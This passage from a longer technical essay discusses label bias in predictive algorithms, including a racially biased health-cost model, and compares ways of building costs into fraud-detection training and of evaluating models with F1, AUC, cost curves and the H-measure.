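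The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust in dealings with doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. To simulate this, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. Because the simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no real model could know in advance, the result measures the size of the disparity rather than what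 a better label would achieve.

To see what a different label would do, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
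| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Every model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so someone comparing them on predictive quality might have considered any of them acceptable.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

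The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

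PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, and reported that the company was working with the researchers on a fix. New York's insurance regulator would investigate, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. The 84% figure comes from stored data, so it doesn't show whether patients later received better care.

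Even the best of these labels doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme. A very ill patient can gain little from an extra appointment, but health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

Later research on this case found that giving a model more information can do harm when the label is poor. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of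 these patients, and it also selected more Black patients.

Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who has good access to care. A fraud model has the same weakness if one of its inputs mainly predicts which customers complain. That input would improve the model's predictions of chargebacks but make it worse at finding thieves.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible labels before training a full model. In a test on the health-cost case, the method could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients. It can only compare labels that somebody has already recorded.

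### Predicting A while hoping for B

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) adapts its title from Kerr's essay on rewards. It argues that algorithms whose labels are mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it widely, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The health algorithm's bias was hard to detect because its scores, when checked against costs, were well calibrated for both groups.

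Mullainathan (2021), in the presentation *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, suggested that the error began with people using "utilization" of health care and "health" as synonyms. He also described a case in which a better label led to a medical discovery. Radiologists' grades of arthritis severity in knee X-rays explained only about 10% of the variation in patients' pain, and adjusting for the grades reduced the racial gap in pain only from 10.6 points to 9.7. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, and it found signs in the images that accounted for more of the gap. A model trained to predict the radiologists' grades would have learned to ignore those signs.

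The argument also applies to predictions of behaviour. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues observe in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that recommender systems predict clicks to try to identify preferences, although people can click mindlessly.

### Testing whether a label is valid

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning, because they can't observe things like depression directly. They call what they want to measure a construct, and ask whether a test is a valid measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied this view to algorithms. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) summarises their argument as being that many failures arise from mismatches between constructs such as "risk" or "merit" and the proxies that represent them. Passi and Barocas (2019) studied what they call problem formulation, the step of turning a vague aim into a variable that a model can predict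 from the available data, where such mismatches can arise.

A British case involved almost the same mismatch as friendly fraud. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions built to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability.

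Coston proposes a statistical test for this kind of confusion. The analyst chooses one or more acceptable labels and one outcome the model should not be predicting, recalibrates the scores separately for each, and compares the model's average loss on them. The model passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts every acceptable label better than the unwanted outcome. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed when the unwanted outcome was gender but not when it was race.

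A shop that records the reasons for disputes could use this test to check whether its scores predict "stolen card" better than "item not as described". Passing would rule out only a confusion between those two reasons. The scores could also fail just because the shop had too little data.

Correlation is a weaker check, since *proxymate* (2026), a framework for validating proxies, warns that estimates based on a proxy can be systematically wrong even when it correlates strongly with the real outcome. It recommends checking whether the labelled cases represent the whole population, whether the proxy is accurate case by case, whether it leads to the right decisions, and whether it still works in other settings. Chargeback labels fail the first of these checks whenever the shop declines orders without letting a sample of them through.

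### Purposes with no usable label

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable, and in their case the medical records already contained a better label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes purposes that are difficult to measure, such as detailed health needs, from those that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour. Courts have arrest records, but arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

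Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a US county to compare models that predicted rearrest with and without information on whether the original arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since the data didn't record who had reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Adding this information improved predictions of reoffending under some assumptions and worsened them under others, and arrest records can't show which assumption is true.

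Statistical correction doesn't remove this difficulty. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method that adjusts for label errors and selective labels together, but it requires knowing the error rates. Coston thinks that if a model fails her validity test, its developers should return to the question of whether the task is suitable for prediction. That objection is strong for bail decisions, where no one can collect the true outcome.

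It is weaker for fraud, because someone can often establish whether a thief placed an order, for example by having the bank ask the cardholder. Checking a few hundred suspicious orders this way wouldn't provide enough labels to train a model, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that even a small sample of true outcomes can help decide which inputs to use. The shop could also use the sample to measure how often its chargeback labels are wrong.

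## Putting costs into training or into the decision afterwards

The shop can account for its costs either after training or during it. It can train the model on log loss, which doesn't take money into account, and then refuse every order above the break-even limit of 25%. Or it can build the costs into the loss function, so that training gives more weight to avoiding expensive mistakes. In several comparisons, building the costs in made no difference or did harm, even though it seems closer to what the owner wants.

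If a model's scores were the true probabilities of fraud, given everything the shop knows about each order, the break-even rule would give the most profitable decisions. Training on costs can therefore help only when the scores are partly wrong, by shifting the model's errors towards orders where they cost little.

### Elkan's theorem on reweighting

Standard training methods produce classifiers meant for a threshold of 0.5. The most common way to adapt them to unequal costs was to change the mix of training examples, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the formula for doing this correctly. Suppose the software refuses orders that score above *s*, but the owner wants to refuse those whose chance of fraud is above *t*. The owner should multiply the number of legitimate orders in the training data by

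(*t*/(1 − *t*)) × ((1 − *s*)/*s*).

This comes to one third when *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 25%. The shop can delete two thirds of its legitimate orders at random, or keep them all and count each as a third of an order in the loss, which engineers call class weighting. Counting every fraud three times has the same effect.

Weighting works because it multiplies the odds. An order with a 25% chance of fraud has odds of 1 to 3, and tripling the weight on frauds makes the odds even, which gives a score of 0.5. In general, an order with true fraud probability *q* gets a score of 3*q*/(3*q* + 1 − *q*), so 5% becomes about 14% and 40% becomes about 67%.

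In theory, the shop makes the same decisions whether it weights the frauds in training and uses a threshold of 50%, or trains without weights and uses a threshold of 25%. It must not do both, because applying the 25% threshold to the weighted scores would count its costs twice and refuse every order with more than a 10% chance of fraud.

Elkan still advised against reweighting, because it had little effect on the two kinds of method he examined. A Bayesian classifier builds separate descriptions of fraudulent and legitimate orders, then combines them with the frequency of each class, which is all that reweighting changes. A decision tree sorts orders through a series of yes-or-no questions. Elkan proved that one formula for choosing the questions gives the same tree whatever the mix of examples, and argued that the mix has little effect with the other common formulas. Pruning, which removes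 branches afterwards, is much more sensitive to the mix. He recommended training on the data as it stands and applying costs to the resulting probabilities.

Weights can also lose their effect in deep neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a network early in training but lose influence as it continues, if the network can separate the training examples completely. L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, two common training techniques, restored some of the effect, but there was no principled way to set them to produce the intended weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) retested this and found that a weighted loss made no difference to deep networks trained on images with classes of unequal size, even with L2 regularisation.

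### When costs can teach a model something

A small example shows how training on costs could still help. Suppose the shop receives these 10,000 orders, and its model is so simple that it can only split them into two groups by one yes-or-no question and must give every order in a group the same score.

| Group | Orders | Frauds | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established customer | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
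| New customer, ordinary address | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| New customer, forwarding address | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The total log loss is 421 if the model uses whether the customer is new and 449 if it uses the forwarding address, so ordinary training picks the first. All new customers then score 8.5%, and the shop accepts every order. If the model had used the address instead, the shop could have refused the 100 riskiest orders and earned $1,800 more.

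Class weighting doesn't fix this. With each fraud counted three times, the customer question still has the lower loss, 944 against 1,052. Training selects the address question only if the loss being minimised is the cost of the decisions. But a slightly more flexible model could use both questions and score all three groups correctly, and then ordinary training with a 25% limit would earn the extra $1,800 too.

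Decision-focused learning means training a model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Much of the research concerns harder decisions than accepting an order, such as choosing a delivery route from predicted travel times. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, observe that the usual loss function in such problems takes no account of the decision, and they design alternatives that do. If the shop's model gives an order a score of 3% instead of 1%, the shop still accepts it, but a score of 28% instead of 22% makes the shop turn away a customer it should have accepted.

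The drawback is computing time. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* that these methods often have to solve the decision problem repeatedly during training. For a decision as simple as accepting or refusing one order, a formula can replace that step.

### Costs that differ by transaction

A class weight treats every fraud alike, whatever the amount. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) put the amount of each transaction into both the threshold and the loss function. They assume that a bank pays a fixed cost *c* to investigate any transaction, fraudulent or not, and loses the full amount *A* of a fraud it misses. The bank should then investigate when the chance of fraud exceeds *c*/*A*. If an investigation costs €10, the threshold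 for a €1,000 payment is 1%.

Butler and colleagues rejected this rule for Amazon because it sends nearly every expensive order to an investigator. It suits a bank better if an honest customer can confirm the payment and complete the purchase.

For training, Höppner and colleagues treat the score *s* as the chance that the bank investigates. Every transaction adds *sc* to the loss, and every fraud also adds (1 − *s*)*A*. For transactions with true probability *q*, the average is

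*qA* + *s*(*c* − *qA*).

This expected cost is a straight line in *s*, so it is lowest at a score of 0 when *qA* is less than *c*, and at a score of 1 when *qA* is greater. A model trained on it therefore learns which decision to make, and its scores are no longer probabilities. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when the score equals the true probability.

The researchers applied this loss to logistic regression and to boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, calling the results cslogit and csboost. They compared each with its ordinary version, using the same limits of *c*/*A* for all four models. On the public card data that Probabl's tutorial uses, cslogit cost €2,006 less than logistic regression on average, and csboost €169 less than ordinary boosted trees. Each test covered half the data, so the savings were about 1.4 cents and 0.1 cents per transaction.

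On 31,763 transactions from a large bank, where the frauds were much bigger, the savings were €0.62 and €3.25 per transaction. Cslogit saved the most money on this data, although it had the worst balance of precision and recall.

Three of the same researchers then took part in a broader comparison, *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022), in which the threshold did better. They used nine public datasets, two on fraud and the rest on marketing, customer loss and lending. They measured savings as the share of cost a model avoids, compared with the cheaper of acting on every case and acting on none. The table gives averages for two kinds of model.

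| Model and training loss | Threshold of 0.5 | Cost-based limits | Cost-based limits, scores recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, log loss | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, cost-weighted log loss | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neural network, log loss | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, cost-weighted log loss | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
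| Neural network, expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The highest savings came from ordinary training with a separate cost-based limit for each case. Boosted trees trained that way also reached 0.41, and no version trained on costs did better. Logistic regression, the most rigid of the three methods, was the only one that benefited from including costs in training, which fits the example of the model with one question.

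Counting the costs twice reduced the weighted network's savings. It saved 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.13 when the researchers applied cost-based thresholds to scores that already included the costs. Recalibrating the scores raised this to 0.36.

### Training with weights of 99 to 1

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found a stronger result against weighting in *Misaligned by Design*. In their experiments, models trained on a weighted loss did worse on that same loss than models trained without the weights.

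Their main example is a neural network that classifies chest X-rays, using 91,324 images, each labelled with one disease or none. The researchers supposed that missing a case of pneumonia was 99 times as bad as missing anything else. They trained one set of networks with a weight of 99 on pneumonia. They trained another set on ordinary log loss, then multiplied each pneumonia score by 99 and rescaled the scores for each image to add up to 1. With only two classes, this would turn a 1% chance of pneumonia into a score of 50%.

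Over five training runs, the mean weighted loss on test images was 0.805 for the networks trained with weights and 0.749 for those weighted afterwards, a reduction of 7%. The worst run with weights applied afterwards (0.755) had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training (0.796). The researchers repeated the comparison for three other diseases, for weights that made every class count equally, and for photographs of cats and maple trees, the hardest classes in two standard image collections. They also measured the weighted value of the final decisions, for which higher is better.

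| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Decisions, weighted training | Decisions, weighted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes equalised | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
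| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighting after training gave a lower average loss than weighting during training in all seven settings, but the decisions improved much less. They were no better for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and for cats the loss fell by 27% while the value of the decisions rose by 0.1%. A better score changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold between two answers.

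Ignoring the costs was worse than either method. Ordinary networks with unadjusted scores did clearly worse on the pneumonia measures than networks trained with weights.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that training does at once. The network learns how likely pneumonia is in each image, and it chooses what score to give for that likelihood. They use this division for analysis and don't suggest that the network works in two steps. A weight of 99 produces the right choice, but it turns a 10% chance of pneumonia into a score of 92% and a 90% chance into 99.9%. Because these scores are so similar, learning to tell the two cases apart barely reduces the loss.

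Weighting one class much more heavily than the other can shrink the drop in loss that a network gets from learning to separate cases. If half the images in a group showed pneumonia, and the network learned to split the group into two equal parts with pneumonia rates of 10% and 90%, ordinary log loss would fall by 0.37 per image. With class weights of 1.98 and 0.02, it would fall by only 0.017. Those weights have a ratio of 99 to 1 and the same total as two weights of 1.

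The effect reverses for very unlikely cases. Splitting a group with a 0.5% chance into halves with 0.1% and 0.9% lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0018 and the weighted loss by 0.0026. Only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so many of them probably belonged in this range, where weighting increases the incentive to learn such distinctions. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive can be stronger at extreme probabilities. Their account may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't clearly predict the pneumonia result.

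The result may have simpler explanations. The training set contained only about 200 images of pneumonia. Each had a weight of 99, so together they made up nearly a quarter of the total weight, and the network could easily have fit accidental features of those images. The weighted networks may also have been poorly calibrated. The researchers evaluated them without recalibration, so a network that had learned just as much but gave exaggerated scores would also have lost the comparison.

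Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reply that, if so, unadjusted ordinary networks should have beaten the weighted ones, but didn't. This reply is weak because the unadjusted scores have a different target, and precision can't make up for that.

The result may also matter less for fraud than for X-rays, because a fraud detector has only two classes. In an earlier study that classified pneumonia as present or absent, three of the four researchers found the same pattern, but the effects were small.

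### Fine-tuning on expected utility

*From Prediction to Decision*, a U.S. Bank study by Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026), found a way to train on costs that did beat ordinary training. The study used 24.4 million synthetic card transactions by 2,000 simulated customers and tested its models on 200 customers left out of training. About 0.11% of the test transactions were fraudulent.

Their model was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It read a customer's transactions as a sequence and learned to predict each field of the next one, including whether it was fraudulent. After about five hours of ordinary training, the researchers trained it for about one more hour on expected utility. For each transaction, they multiplied the payoff from blocking it by the model's score and the payoff from passing it by one minus the score, then added the two. The payoffs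 grew with the transaction amount.

Like the loss in cslogit, this formula is linear in the score and tends to push scores to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore added a penalty, which they call an anchor, for moving far from the original model's scores, and kept a small amount of the ordinary training.

They compared the result with the original model combined with a cost-based threshold that depended on the amount, and with several standard remedies for rare classes. Oversampling repeats the frauds until both classes are equally common. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. The ranking measure in the table summarises precision across all levels of recall, with 1 being perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between scores and actual frequencies.

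| Method | Utility per 1,000 decisions | Ranking | Calibration error | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.19 | – | – | 0% |
| Ordinary training, cost-based threshold | 1.173 | 0.690 | 0.00030 | 0.12% |
| The same, with the most flexible recalibration | 1.204 | 0.679 | 0.00008 | 0.15% |
| Class weighting | −0.76 | 0.695 | 0.0126 | 2.44% |
| Class weighting with the anchor | −0.34 | 0.697 | 0.0107 | 1.99% |
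| Focal loss | −28.8 | 0.693 | 0.0948 | 31.2% |
| Oversampling | 0.06 | 0.724 | 0.0083 | 1.57% |
| Expected utility | 1.257 | 0.738 | 0.00064 | 0.14% |
| Perfect decisions | 1.58 | – | – | 0.11% |

The model trained on expected utility beat the ordinary model in all ten repetitions with different random seeds. Golgoon and colleagues reported a gain of about $12 per 1,000 transactions.

That figure depends on a generous table of payoffs, in which missing a fraud loses its full amount and blocking one earns its full amount minus a small review cost. Elkan warned that every entry in such a table should be measured from the same baseline. If that baseline is the moment before the decision, blocking a fraud only avoids a loss. Elkan allowed an extra $20 for stopping a fraud because it might prevent others, but crediting the full amount assumes that each block prevents another fraud of the same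 size. Without that assumption, the gain would probably be smaller.

### Better ranking, not better calibration

Golgoon and colleagues tested whether the gain from expected utility training came only from better calibration. Recalibration can stretch or compress the scores but can't reverse the order of two transactions. They tried three recalibration methods on the original model, and the most flexible raised utility by 0.031, or 37% of the gain from expected utility training. The resulting model had one-eighth the calibration error of the expected utility model but lower utility.

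The rest of the gain came from better ranking, with the score rising from 0.690 to 0.738. The researchers attribute this to the payoffs, which make each transaction influence training in proportion to the money at stake. The anchor wasn't responsible for the improvement. In a test with three seeds, the model without the anchor still beat the original, 1.278 against 1.235, and adding the anchor to class weighting did not lift that method above approving everything.

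But the study lacks an important comparison, because the original model never received the extra hour of training. That model had learned to predict every field in the records, while the extra training concentrated on fraud. Oversampling also concentrated on fraud, and it raised the ranking to 0.724 even though it ignored the amounts. An extra hour of training with ordinary log loss on the fraud field alone might have produced much of the improvement without using costs in training.

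The class weight of about 900 made up for the rarity of fraud and did not reflect costs. In theory, such a weight gives a transaction with an average chance of fraud a score of about 50%, well above the cost-based threshold of about 5% for the largest amounts. The brief extra training didn't raise the scores that far, but the model still blocked 20 times as many transactions as the original. Golgoon and colleagues recalibrated the original model but none of the weighted ones. Recalibrating the class-weighted model would probably have recovered most of the lost utility, as it did for Vanderschueren and colleagues, because that model ranked transactions slightly better than the original did.

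### What happens when the costs are wrong

A shop seldom knows its costs exactly, especially the cost of a false decline (blocking an honest customer). Golgoon and colleagues tested the effect of this uncertainty by varying the true cost of a false decline from a quarter of the value used in training to eight times that value. They reset the thresholds to match each new cost but didn't retrain the models.

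Training the expected utility model on outdated costs evidently did little harm, since it kept its lead throughout. It scored 1.28 against 1.21 at a quarter of the original cost, and 1.09 against 1.00 at eight times the original, where it scored higher in nine of ten seeds.

This covers a shop that discovers its mistake and corrects the threshold, but not one that keeps using the wrong cost, and it doesn't cover errors in the cost of missed fraud. The four-band example gives some reassurance about the threshold alone, because the best policy there stayed the same over a wide range of losses per fraud.

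Ignoring differences between transactions can cost more than accounting for them. In the comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, the ordinary neural network had a savings score of 0.41 when each case had its own decision threshold and 0.35 when all cases shared one threshold based on average costs.

Errors in the costs are also easier to correct when the costs are applied after training. A shop that trains on log loss can simply change its limit, and it can use the same model for products with different margins. If it uses cslogit, it may have to train again, because the scores mostly reflect decisions made under the old costs.

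### Why the studies disagree

Autor and colleagues and Golgoon and colleagues both found that class weighting did worse than ordinary training with costs applied afterwards. The gap was much larger in one study than in the other, partly because the X-ray experiments used a decision rule that matched the weights, while the U.S. Bank study applied its threshold on top of the weights. The two groups disagree about whether a more careful cost objective can add anything, but Autor and colleagues didn't test one.

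The order of training may matter. The U.S. Bank model had already learned from log loss before it trained on the payoffs, which avoids most of the problem that Autor and colleagues describe. Their account implies that adding costs this late should improve only the choice of score. But the ranking improved too, so the model was still learning to recognise fraud, either because of the payoffs or because of the extra hour of training.

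A class weight also can't capture how payoffs vary with the amount. Metzler and colleagues' French retailer is another example. Moving the threshold of an ordinary model recovered part of the missing profit, and the best model trained on monetary payoffs recovered more, although the two models also differed in other ways.

Training on expected utility also helps only if there is room for better decisions. Golgoon and colleagues also tested their method on customers about to leave a bank and on loans likely to default. With the costs they assumed, the best policy was to intervene in almost every case, and training on expected utility gained nothing. A shop should likewise expect no gain if nearly all its orders score far from its limit.

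Ordinary training with a cost-based decision threshold is therefore the sensible starting point. A shop could then train the model further on expected profit, train a copy for the same amount of extra time on log loss, and compare the two after recalibrating both.

The shop can't learn from either study how long any gain would last. Golgoon and colleagues divided their data by customer, not by date, so they didn't test the model on later fraud, and neither study tested a model in live use. The simulated transactions also had a correct label for every fraud. In a real shop, training that weights each order by its value would give the most influence to disputes over expensive goods, including those from customers who did place the order.

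## Choosing between models on test data

The usual way for the shop to choose between trained models is to run each one on stored orders left out of training and compare a single number. Researchers often report F1 or the area under the ROC curve, because accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare and because raising precision often lowers recall. The shop can calculate either metric without knowing its costs, but each still suits some costs better than others.

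### F1 and its hidden threshold

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In terms of counts, this is 2*C*/(*D* + *K*), where *C* is the number of frauds caught, *D* is the number of orders declined and *K* is the total number of frauds. The formula doesn't include the number of good sales.

A shop that picks its threshold by F1 implicitly assumes a ratio between the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of a false decline. This ratio changes with the model, even though the shop's real costs don't. Declining one more order with fraud probability *p* adds *p* to *C* on average and 1 to *D*. That raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach. For a model with a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold is a fraud probability of 40%, which makes sense if a missed fraud costs 1.5 times as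 much as a false decline. For a model with a best F1 of 0.3, the threshold is 15% and the implied ratio is 5.7.

F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 50%. It is always too low for the software company in the four-band example, which breaks even at 75%.

F1 also rises when fraud is more common in the test data, even if the model is no better. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, examined a popular dataset on churn (customers leaving a company). Some researchers balance such data by adding artificial leavers, each a blend of two real ones. When Roy did this before setting the test data aside, average F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.84. Roy attributes the rise to leakage, because about 37% of the artificial training examples were blends involving a customer from the test data. But the procedure also raised the share of leavers in the test data from 27% to 50%, which by itself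 would lift F1 to about 0.68.

### A higher AUC and a lower profit

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of frauds caught against the share of legitimate orders declined as the threshold changes. The area under it, called the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate order, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

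Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 orders are fraudulent, and it is choosing between two calibrated models that each sort orders into two bands. Model A finds a small group of orders that are nearly all fraudulent. Model B finds a large group that contains most of the fraud, along with many honest customers' orders. The last two rows show the profit for the $100 shop and for a seller with a 5% margin. The shop gains $30 on a good order and loses $90 on a fraudulent one, while the other seller gains $5 and loses $95.

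| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk band | 100 orders, 80 fraudulent | 2,000 orders, 180 fraudulent |
| Low-risk band | 9,900 orders, 120 fraudulent | 8,000 orders, 20 fraudulent |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Best F1 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Profit, $100 shop (25% limit) | $282,600 | $276,000 |
| Profit, 5%-margin seller (5% limit) | $37,500 | $38,000 |

Model B has a higher AUC than Model A but earns the $100 shop $6,600 less. The orders Model B rates as high-risk have a 9% chance of fraud, which is below the shop's 25% limit, so the shop accepts every order and gets no benefit from the model. The low-margin seller should decline those orders, and Model B is slightly better for that seller. Both businesses would choose Model A if they went by F1 and Model B if they went by AUC, so either measure would lead one of them to choose the worse model.

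### Hand's objection to AUC

The statistician David Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC has a deeper flaw than ignoring costs. Suppose a shop doesn't know its break-even limit. It could list the limits it considers plausible, find the lowest cost a model can achieve at each, and average these costs, giving more weight to likelier limits. Hand proved that AUC amounts to an average of this kind. If π is the share of fraud and costs are in units of *g* + *l* per order, the average cost is

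2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

The problem is that each limit's weight is the share of orders that the model itself scores at that level, so the weights change with the model. AUC puts 99% of the weight on a limit of 1.2% and 1% on a limit of 80% for Model A, but 80% on a limit of 0.25% and 20% on a limit of 9% for Model B. Neither set includes the shop's actual limit of 25%, and a shop has no reason to change its beliefs about its costs when it switches models. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

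Hand's real example is less striking. It compares two simple models of bank customers, both barely better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591. The H-measure, which Hand proposed as a replacement, ranks them the other way round, at 0.038 and 0.035.

The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that Hand's result depends on the owner always using the best threshold for the costs. They assume instead that the owner picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all balances between the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the average loss is then

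(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4,

and the weights are the same for every model. This makes AUC consistent, but only for an owner who ignores costs when setting the threshold. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4 under this formula, because of the badly chosen thresholds. Flach and colleagues have a stronger point when they say that assuming the best threshold is too optimistic, since a threshold that is best on one set of data may be poor on the next.

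Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, answered that the inconsistency in AUC remains even when costs are left out. AUC can also be written as a weighted average of the share of correct decisions across possible thresholds, and the weights still differ from model to model.

They accept AUC in one case, when a company can investigate only a fixed share of transactions. The company then has to take the riskiest ones, so the threshold should depend on the model. AUC is consistent in that case, but it treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A shop with time to review 100 of its 10,000 orders would catch 80 frauds with Model A and about nine with Model B. With time for 2,000 reviews, it would catch about 103 with Model A and 180 with Model B. A shop that knows its capacity should just compare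 how many frauds each model would catch at that capacity.

### Measures that include costs

The simplest alternative is the expected cost of mistakes per order at the threshold the shop will use:

(*g* × false declines + *l* × missed frauds) / orders.

This is $1.14 for Model A and $1.80 for Model B, and it always ranks models in the same order as profit. To calculate it, the shop needs both costs and the threshold.

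A cost curve shows the result for every possible balance of costs. Flach and colleagues credit the method to Drummond and Holte. The horizontal axis is

*z* = π*l* / (π*l* + (1 − π)*g*),

the part of the potential losses that comes from fraud. The vertical axis is *z* times the share of frauds missed, plus (1 − *z*) times the share of legitimate orders declined, using the best threshold for each *z*. The curves for the two models cross where *z* is about 0.27, which corresponds to a break-even limit of 5.3%. Model A is cheaper for limits from there up to 80%, and Model B for limits between 0.25% and 5.3%.

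So the shop may not need to work out its exact costs. Its limit could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on how refused customers behave, but Model A is better throughout that range.

The H-measure reduces this information to one number. Let *Q*(*t*) be the model's lowest possible cost at break-even limit *t*, and *Q*₀(*t*) the cost of accepting everything or declining everything, whichever is cheaper. Then

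H = 1 − ∫*Q*(*t*)*u*(*t*)d*t* / ∫*Q*₀(*t*)*u*(*t*)d*t*,

where *u*(*t*) is the weight on each limit. A useless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Hand wants users to choose the weights from knowledge of the problem, but also to report H with a standard default, 6*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest at a limit of 50%.

With the default weights, H is 0.31 for Model A and 0.01 for Model B. These values would badly mislead the low-margin seller, because less than 1% of the weight falls on limits below 5.3%. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) changes the default so that the most likely limit equals the share of the rare class, here 2%. This raises the weight on limits below 5.3% to about 10%.

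Hand admits that the default is arbitrary, but considers that less serious than judging each model by different costs. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects the H-measure for its arbitrary assumptions and also criticizes AUC. Flach and colleagues show that H is a rescaled version of the area under a cost curve, with different weights and a dependence on how common each class is. They see no better justification for either change. Hand's argument against AUC is sound for an owner who sets the threshold according to costs, but it doesn't justify any particular default.

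Churn researchers have a measure built around their own decision, which is whether to offer a customer a discount to stay. Verbraken, Verbeke and Baesens introduced expected maximum profit in 2013. Suppose a customer who stays is worth *V*, the discount costs *d*, and contacting someone costs *f*. A fraction γ of the would-be leavers accept the offer and stay, while loyal customers who receive it simply take the discount. If π is now the share of leavers, and the company contacts a share *r* of them and a share *s* of the loyal customers, its profit per customer is

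π*r*[γ(*V* − *d*) − *f*] − (1 − π)*s*(*d* + *f*).

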